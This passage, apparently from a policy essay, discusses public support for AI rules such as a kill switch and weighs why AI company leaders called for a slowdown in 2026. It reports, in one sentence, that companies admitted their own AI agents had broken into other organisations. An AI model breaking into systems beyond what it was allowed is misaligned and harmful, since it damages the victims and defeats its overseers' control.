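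More hopefully, Engagious found that its participants supported compulsory incident reports, government testing and a "kill switch" whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for voters in general, campaigners need not convince the public that AI could cause extinction to win support for rules that would make it less likely. They would still have to convince the officials who write the detailed rules, because an official who thinks only of chatbots and children has no reason to require audits of models that the public will never use.

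### What the company leaders' change of mind can show

Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Altman and Musk publicly endorsed his call. This shows that what a chief executive can say without looking foolish can change.

It is much harder to show that demands changed what was politically possible. Campaigners had been asking for a pause since March 2023, but Amodei, Altman and Musk changed their position within two months of Amodei's and Altman's companies admitting that their own agents had broken into other organisations. Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Zuckerberg had heard the same demands and read the same news but did not join them. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the campaign, though four men are a very small sample, and each had commercial reasons for what he said.

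The campaign may still have mattered by giving the leaders something to agree to. Without three years of argument about pauses, a frightened executive might have asked only for better network security. Nobody can test what would have happened in 2026 without the campaigners.

The change may also affect public opinion less than it might appear to, since conservatives in the July sessions had dismissed warnings from these same three men. It probably matters more to other developers. Altman would now find it embarrassing to refuse a rival's offer to pause, whatever his reasons for agreeing with Amodei, while Zuckerberg has left himself free to refuse.
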